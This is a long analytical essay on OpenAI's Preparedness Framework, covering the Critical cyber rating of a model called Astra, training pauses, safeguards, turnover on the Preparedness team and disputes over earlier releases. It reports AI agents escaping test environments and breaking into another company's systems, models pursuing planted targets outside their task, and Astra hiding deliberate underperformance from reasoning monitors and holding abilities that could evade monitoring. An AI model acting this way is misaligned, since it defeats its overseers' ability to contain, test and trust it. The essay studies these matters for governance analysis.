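It is unclear whether this amounts to zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's own experts tested only two products in the work it describes, and in one case they gave the model a second instruction. Irregular's results could support either answer. OpenAI therefore had a respectable argument for rating Astra only High, and didn't use it. This counts in the framework's favour, although OpenAI had built most of the controls by 1 September, which made the rating easier to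 accept than it would have been in early August. The harder decision was to act on 7 August, when the company knew only that it couldn't rule the rating out.

OpenAI also built 22 challenges from software resembling the components that contain models inside its own systems. Astra defeated ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. Further barriers surround the real components, but the result helps explain why OpenAI wanted stricter isolation while Astra was still in development.

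### The safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient

OpenAI considered two ways Astra might cause severe harm. A criminal could use it to attack hardened systems, or the model could do something harmful that nobody asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably as a defence against criminals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, and half of the prompts came from attackers that had also supplied Astra's training data. However, OpenAI ran the test without the additional filters that protect the public product, which made it harder for Astra. About one prompt in twelve still got through the model's own defences, so much of the protection depends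 on the other layers.

Those layers include classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer, a second model that reviews suspicious exchanges, and stricter refusals for accounts that look risky. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and the company says it countered them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

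OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got them first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, were similar, at 5% and 90%. OpenAI was already limiting these functions before any model reached Critical, so the new rating explains less of the restriction than the September announcement might suggest.

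The safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself rest on training and monitoring. In tests modelled on the July incident, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach it in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the limits of such tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason for doubt is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

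OpenAI monitors what Astra does for customers and can automatically stop a task that looks unauthorised. The monitoring runs while Astra works, so a harmful action can happen before the task is stopped. It also relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not find Astra attempting this without being told to, but concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably, which is a problem for a framework that relies on test scores.

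The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing how these abilities would affect Astra's behavior as an agent. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published many scores to support this decision, but not the scores at which it would have held Astra back.

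### Three stoppages

OpenAI described, in the past tense, a pause that had followed the July incident and was already over, but ABC News reported on 18 August that the company was "pausing a type of machine learning" that day. The largest run was still on hold, as were many jobs that did not yet meet the new security requirements. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI explained several decisions in one post, and they differ in scope and in their connection to the framework.

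| What stopped | When | Reason OpenAI gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | From 7 August, ending job by job | Astra might be Critical | Yes in substance: a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | To strengthen research systems and extend monitoring | No |
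| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment first | Partly: it required safeguards, but OpenAI chose how demanding to make them |

The first stoppage is tied fairly directly to the framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework requires safeguards for Astra even when it is used internally, and that the company paused work that lacked them until staff could make it comply. Work that already met the controls continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first.

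The two-week pause would probably have happened without any framework. OpenAI linked it to the July incident, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the company to stop training after an accident. The nearest provision is a promise to review safeguards when there is evidence that they aren't working. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, already needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but the framework doesn't make clear whether a cybersecurity test counts as internal use. OpenAI could therefore leave some tests unmonitored without obviously breaking its own rules.

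It is less clear whether the framework required OpenAI to hold the largest run. If OpenAI expected future versions of Astra to be at least as capable, the framework required safeguards for their training too. But OpenAI also gave reasons beyond cybersecurity. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour before going ahead, and that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In its account of the restart in September, OpenAI mentioned only new requirements for the safety and security of the training environment. It did not explain what evidence of alignment had satisfied it, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

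### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much it had spent. The most precise figure it gave is for monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. This expense will continue, because OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added a similar system for Astra's customers, also at what it called significant cost.

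The testing appears to have used much less computing power than training. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 chip-hours, measured on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which could have supplied that many chip-hours in two hours, and probably in less because they are likely to be faster than A100s. OpenAI's estimate leaves out the computing power that the attacking models used, so the total was higher, but it was still small compared with training.

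The sales lost to the delay are hard to estimate. OpenAI had never announced a launch date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can measure how late it was. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the development and release, and a White House official had spoken to Axios in August of "plans to delay the release". But according to mtslive's *OpenAI paces the frontier*, Altman implied that the restrictions announced on 18 August might not affect Astra's launch. Mowshowitz's *AI #181*, written soon after the first announcement, also described the model as still on track for wide release. If Astra was a full four weeks late, the rough method used earlier for a three-month delay gives lost sales of about $1 billion at most, and the true figure may be much lower.

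OpenAI also warned that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, defended the limits on cyber functions in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. He argued that the same abilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but, without safeguards, would also make attackers more effective. The added inconvenience came at a bad time for OpenAI, which had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

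### How the pause compares with the halt rule

The halt rule applies once a model has reached Critical. By OpenAI's account, Astra formally reached that level on 1 September, when OpenAI announced it in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient. The new requirements were in place by then, and OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run four days earlier. Going by the formal dates, the rule did not require OpenAI to halt work for any length of time.

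That count is harsh, because OpenAI had begun to act 25 days earlier. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework also requires extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical, and commits the company to start preparing them when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI met both commitments. Neither clause has a deadline, so OpenAI could have spent August collecting evidence and added the safeguards more slowly without breaching the framework.

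A stricter reader might say the halt should have started on 7 August, because a model that may be Critical should be treated as Critical. OpenAI would then have had to stop developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. It probably didn't have one that day. Its announcement described controls that it was still implementing, and on 18 August it reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks. Some Astra training and testing continued throughout, and OpenAI seems to have been writing the rules for this work while it was under way. It did better with the largest run, which restarted after the requirements had been defined.

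OpenAI has published descriptions of its safeguards, some of them quite specific. For example, if staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It has also published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. But it has not yet published the promised rewrite of the framework, or a Critical standard that outsiders could use to check the next model.

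There is a reasonable case for not halting all work on Astra. OpenAI could not have established whether the model was Critical without running it, and the browser test took 41 hours of the model's work. A total stop would also have interrupted the research meant to make the model safe. The weakness in the framework is that it let OpenAI control when the strictest rule took effect. OpenAI had enough evidence on 6 August to take seriously the possibility that Astra was Critical, but it made the formal finding only when it was ready to release the model. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it delayed the finding on purpose, but a less careful company could do so without violating the framework.

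### Other reasons to slow down

The July incident is the strongest rival explanation for the pause. OpenAI had slowed its research before the Astra finding, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the incident had prompted a broader rethink at AI companies of how to develop models safely. OpenAI said on 18 August that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI tied a few steps specifically to the Astra finding, which helps separate the finding's effect from that of the July breach. After the breach, OpenAI extended monitoring to RL training and tests with tools. After the finding, it extended monitoring again, to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security level to Astra work because, it said, the model might be Critical. Astra had taken no part in the breach, so the later steps are hard to attribute to the breach alone. They are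 good evidence that the framework changed something, though controls are easier to add when a company is already rebuilding its systems.

Pressure from officials may have contributed. The Trump administration was preparing a process for reviewing models before release and had briefed selected companies that week. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). But the White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which sounds more like OpenAI was reporting a decision than complying with a request. OpenAI may still have wanted to act before officials forced it to.

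The planned stock market listing could have given OpenAI a reason either to continue or to pause. Investors like growth, but a second break-in, this time by a more capable model, would have been very hard to explain in a prospectus. OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had left, and the company had reportedly broken up its Preparedness team days before the finding. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he's right, the pause was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, and the framework was a convenient way to announce it.

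OpenAI may also have wanted publicity, since announcing that a model may be too good at hacking advertises its ability. The company made bold claims when it launched Astra, and Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed it had reached artificial general intelligence. But publicity is a poor explanation for the less visible measures, because OpenAI could have attracted attention by announcing the rating without holding back its largest training run or spending so much on monitoring.

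The incident probably caused most of the lost research time, and the framework probably led to a smaller set of controls on Astra. The framework also gave OpenAI a name for what it had found and led the public to expect a response. Without the Critical threshold, the early August test results might have led to the same controls, but the public would have been less likely to hear about them the next day.

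### Whether OpenAI acted in time

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" and said the aim was to share Astra safely with defenders. The timing gives him a strong argument, because OpenAI acted while the evidence was incomplete and accepted restrictions that the halt rule did not yet require. Its main rival, Anthropic, took the opposite position on 14 August, saying that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

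Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also considered the pause a good sign. She thinks a developer needs to wait only until it meets a reasonable standard of safety, not for a fixed period. By that test, four weeks could be enough if the safeguards work.

The critics' best argument is that OpenAI started late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, pointed out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. Astra demanded more of the same containment. OpenAI had published a Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2023 and had treated its models as High in that category since February 2026, so it had time to prepare a Critical standard before it needed one. But it built much of its protection only after other models had broken into another company's systems.

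Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected that no single company's temporary pause would be enough to keep humans in charge, and he called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. He was objecting to relying on companies at all, so OpenAI could not have answered him by following the Preparedness Framework more strictly.

Freedman was more sympathetic to OpenAI, which he thought was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he doubted that the restraint would last. He told Axios that how long such efforts continue will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Astra made verification harder, because its reasoning gives OpenAI's monitors less information than its predecessor's did.

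## The people who run the framework: OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, using evidence that other people gather. In 2023 OpenAI gave the work of gathering it to the Preparedness team. The team has since had three heads and a long period without one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the team no longer existed, which OpenAI denies.

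### What the team was for

In the 2023 text, OpenAI made the team responsible for designing and running the tests for dangerous capabilities and keeping a scorecard of the results. The team also had to collect evidence of misuse, forecast when risks would rise, and look for dangers not yet listed. If a risk developed quickly, the team could ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to handle its report urgently.

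The team was to report monthly to SAG, OpenAI's leadership and the board, so a worrying forecast would reach the board without an executive having to pass it on. But leadership could change how often the team reported.

The team also managed safety drills, in which the company would rehearse an emergency so that people had a default response ready. SAG was to call for a drill at least once a year. The drills were partly meant to help the company learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". This is the clearest admission in the 2023 text that OpenAI's own business could interfere with safety.

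Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, doesn't mention a Preparedness team. OpenAI kept most of the team's tasks but usually assigned them to "we" or "our team".

| Task | 2023 text | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Preparedness team designs and runs them | "Our team" develops or adopts them |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to SAG, leadership and the board | A Capabilities Report to SAG before each release that the framework covers |
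| Forecasts | Preparedness team | "Our forecasts", with no named owner |
| Unlisted dangers | Preparedness team looks for them and argues for adding them | OpenAI periodically reviews its categories |
| Urgent requests to SAG | Preparedness team | "We" |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority |

SAG oversees the whole process together with "the safety organization leader". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but OpenAI dropped its 2023 promise to send the board documents without being asked.

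These changes let OpenAI break up the team without amending or breaching the framework. Under the 2023 text, it would have had to rewrite several pages first. The loss of the drills also matters, because drills test managers. OpenAI's reason was that continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, is more durable. That may well be true of the safeguards, but red-teaming doesn't show how an executive will behave when a finding threatens a launch.

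### Three heads and a vacancy

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the team's first head. He held the title by 6 December 2023, when he submitted the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a US Senate forum. Three days later, in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he described a new team he was still building.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to AI reasoning research without announcing it. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites a report in The Information that the move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

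Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Candela gave up the post around late March 2025, again without a company announcement, and became an intern on a team that builds healthcare applications. He disclosed the move on LinkedIn in mid-April, a day before OpenAI published version 2, which he had helped prepare.

An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that the company had brought all safety governance under SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had distributed preparedness work across several teams. This arrangement, or at least this description of it, was recent, since OpenAI (2025) had still listed "our preparedness team" in a February update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris.

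The top post seems to have stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity that month, so it had probably approached the threshold without a head of Preparedness. Scandinaro, who now studies the implications of self-improving AI systems, held the job for about five months, and none of the three heads appears to have lasted a year.

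### Did OpenAI disband the team?

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, shortly after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarises the report, adds that OpenAI divided the work among existing groups, with different groups handling cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

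"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that appears above The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

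Both sides agree that the work continues and that different senior people are responsible for different subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change, and OpenAI doesn't dispute Scandinaro's move in its statement. The two sides disagree about whether these people still form a team, but this may partly be a disagreement about what "team" means, since three specialists with one boss are a team on an organisation chart even if they sit in different departments and rarely work together.

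The reporting line matters more than the name. The Next Web had complained that no single team now has a full view of the risks. If all three leads report to Jain, at least she does, and she can notice when one group applies a softer standard than another. But OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who is responsible for forecasting or for finding dangers outside the three categories. The 2023 text had given both jobs to the Preparedness team, and neither clearly belongs to any one group in a structure divided by subject.

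The change may also have been less abrupt than "disbanded" suggests, because OpenAI had described the work as distributed 15 months earlier. Scandinaro may have reunited it in between. If not, the Financial Times may have been reporting the last step of a change that began in early 2025.

### The teams that went before

OpenAI has closed other groups with related purposes. In May 2024 it closed the superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never got what it was promised.

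In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI readiness team when Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for that work, resigned. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Brundage warned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it, and said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

The mission alignment team was smaller and had a different job. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit everyone. It closed the team in early 2026, moved the seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

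Closing the mission alignment team took little away from the Preparedness Framework because the team didn't test models for dangerous capabilities. The closure of the superalignment team is more relevant because OpenAI had promised that team a specific amount of resources. Version 2 of the framework sets no comparable figure for preparedness work, so outsiders have no resource commitment to check.

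### Who left in 2026

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reports that the new vice president oversees both teams. Agarwal, who had chaired SAG in 2025, also left in July. Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August.

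The departures have a less worrying explanation. Before its stock market listing, OpenAI was replacing senior people throughout the company, including its chief revenue officer. One source told Axios that insiders saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Even so, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and a former chair of SAG in the same month that it reportedly reorganised the Preparedness team. Their replacements may be just as good, but they would have had only weeks to learn the job before the Astra finding.

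David Robinson's resignation in October is harder to explain as routine turnover. Robinson led transparency work on the safety team and had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic (translated into Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*) that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September.

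Robinson argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error", that this method inevitably fails from time to time, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful. Mądry had told the Senate forum in 2023 that much of OpenAI's understanding had come from iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and learning from how people use it. Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

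OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). His criticism is striking because he led the drafting of the rules. He also describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he's right, a company can fall short of the care its framework is meant to ensure even when no one decides to ignore the framework.

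### What staff add to a written policy

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2023 text, Mowshowitz observed that the framework relies on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Much of this happens in small technical choices, such as how long a test runs. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser. If OpenAI's experts had given it only one day, they would have recorded a failure under the same written threshold.

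Testers also know details that a summary leaves out, such as which runs crashed, which targets were easy and which results surprised those present. SAG and the chief executive mostly depend on what the testers choose to report. A tester who thinks a finding is serious can ask for more time, raise the finding again after a meeting goes badly, or tell the board. As a last resort, the tester can resign and speak publicly, as Robinson did.

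Staff can do this only if they don't expect to be punished for it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

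OpenAI disputes this. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also called the investigation thorough (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company did not say which information the researchers had mishandled.

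Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. An AI company also has good reason to guard its secrets, including from rivals' safety researchers. But the three fear that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Staff who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they're allowed to. Legal protection for whistleblowers may help in some cases, but it's a poor substitute for staff being able to call an outside evaluator without fearing for their jobs.

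### One central team or experts in every team

Colleagues can send warnings to a central safety team and then forget about them. The team may learn about a new training method only after the engineers have used it, and it may lack the specialist knowledge to test it well. Biology and hacking have little in common, so there is little reason to expect one small group to excel at both. Experts who work beside the engineers hear about problems sooner and can get safeguards built before a model is finished. The Next Web points out that many security departments have spread out their staff for this reason and considered it an improvement.

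One argument for a central team is that its experts are under less pressure to approve a model. An expert inside a product or research group may answer to a manager whose main task is to ship the model, and who may also decide the expert's pay and promotion. The expert might then soften a result without being told to. A separate team is freer to report unwelcome results, and regulators and reporters know whom to ask when something goes wrong. One former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible.

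Some risks also span more than one subject. In version 2, OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A biology expert could do excellent work and still rely on a monitoring system that the cybersecurity team has begun to doubt, so someone needs to see both sets of results.

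OpenAI's history weakens the case for centralisation a little. The company moved two heads of the central team aside without announcing it, and the team never had the power to stop a release. The arrangement OpenAI describes also isn't fully dispersed, because the leads report to a head of safety and not to product managers, which would protect them from some of the pressure. It would protect them less if Jain herself answers to the new vice president, who is responsible for both research and safety, because the same conflict would then exist one level higher.

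Spreading out the people who run the tests seems reasonable and may well improve the tests. But a small central group is better suited to forecasting, comparing results across subjects and telling the board bad news. Under the 2023 text, the team could reach the board through a monthly report, which OpenAI could restore without reorganizing its staff.

### The Critical finding as a test

OpenAI made its preliminary Critical finding on Astra on 6 August 2026, about a week after the reported break-up. The finding still reached people with authority, and they acted on it. This counts against the more alarming readings of the Financial Times report, such as that the reorganisation had destroyed the company's ability to recognise a dangerous model.

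It is much weaker evidence about whether the new structure is a good one. The threshold and probably most of the tests and expertise came from the old arrangement, and a week is too short for any of them to decay. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so the credit could belong to former members of the team, to SAG or to an executive. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, the team was not broken up, so the finding is not evidence about the effects of a break-up.

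The circumstances also made the finding unusually easy to press. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, people were already watching for cyber risks, and a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute. The same people would find it much harder to press a borderline biology result that arrived a few days before a launch, with no recent incident to draw attention to the risk.

A somewhat harder case came about two months later. Constantin reports that at the end of September or the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI gave up a planned product, and by then the new arrangement had been in place long enough to deserve some of the credit.

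## Releases said to have outrun a framework or a safety promise

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual, since most public disputes about safety frameworks concern models that a company released. In 2024, OpenAI's testers said they had too little time. In 2025, Google and xAI were late in publishing safety results. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its framework required, which is the most serious of these charges and the hardest to settle.

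### GPT-4o and the week of testing

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. The first version of the Preparedness Framework followed in December. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply it, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal.

OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from some employees. The company sent out launch party invitations before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who described the episode anonymously for fear of retaliation. They weren't saying that the model was dangerous. Employees expected it to pass, but many were dismayed to see the new procedure treated as an afterthought.

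An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the Preparedness team said a week was enough to finish the tests but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it".

The same team member also described preparations that reflect better on OpenAI than the party does. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the process and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little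 time to study the results.

The fallback plan was a clever way to protect a safety test from a deadline. If the test had gone badly, OpenAI could still have launched with the earlier, somewhat lower-quality version, so the testers could have reported a bad result more easily. The plan would have helped much less if the problem had also affected the earlier version or had taken more than a week to find.

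OpenAI launched the model on schedule. The system card rated it medium overall, which the framework allowed. The framework also set no minimum time for testing, so the compressed week of testing probably broke no rule. Outsiders could not see the rating until OpenAI published the card in August 2024, about three months after the launch.

### Reports of testing cut to days

After releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for safety testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had cut that time. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described a cut from months to days. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, whereas testers had only days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said a person familiar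 with the o3 tests, quoted by Windows Central. This person blamed demand for the product and called the haste "reckless".

The report also contained two technical complaints, which are more informative than the number of days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains both. OpenAI had said it would test customised versions of its models for misuse, for example by training a model further on biology to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave results from this kind of test only for GPT-4o. If a newer model would gain more from the extra training, testing it without that training understates the risk.

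The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions saved during a model's development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but outsiders could not check how much changed in the last weeks.

OpenAI's general defence was that it had automated much of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed out that no common standard requires the extra training. The automation defence has some force, because a thousand automated tests can run in parallel in an afternoon. Calendar time is therefore a crude measure of effort, and OpenAI could well have tested more in a week in 2025 than in a month in 2023.

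But some abilities only show up in long tests, and running more short tests in parallel won't reveal them. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later OpenAI model on difficult security work, the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework within days of the Financial Times report. Like the first version, it sets no minimum testing period, so a tester given three days cannot cite a clause that requires more time.

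### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the late model card

Google had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the report that OpenAI calls a system card. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", but members of the public could already use the model.

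Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Outside experts complained that it was thin and did not mention Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google disclosed in a later, fuller report that the model had reached an early-warning score for assistance with cyberattacks, though not the capability threshold itself.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and TIME first reported it. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed schedule. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

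The parliamentarians had the better argument about wording. A company that can call a widely available model "experimental" can delay its report for as long as it likes, and a customer or a government would want to know the early-warning result at launch. The letter is much weaker as evidence about safety. The late report shows that Google put the launch ahead of publication, but not whether it also put the launch ahead of testing. Google may have finished every important test before 25 March and been slow to write them up. Since it found that the model was below the threshold, its framework would probably have allowed the release on the same day anyway.

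### Grok 4: no report at launch

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less in place. It too had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a draft framework that applied only to future models. It said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both worked for competitors, which Barak acknowledged, and both of their employers had faced complaints about their own reports. But the omission was a plain fact that anyone could confirm. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The public could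 not see the results.

On 20 August, six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and a finished risk management framework. The card described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI also published cards for later models, including Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 that autumn, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with a fuller framework in its summer 2026 index.

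Outside criticism may have helped prompt xAI to publish its safety documents, although the company had promised a framework before anyone complained about Grok 4. European rules for general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025, and their influence is hard to separate from that of embarrassment. In any case, the pressure led xAI to publish documents, but Grok 4 stayed on sale during the six weeks when the company had published neither a finished framework nor a test result for it.

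### GPT-5.3-Codex: a cautious rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. The company was trying to regain the lead in AI coding from rivals such as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported Sam Altman's announcement that this was OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity.

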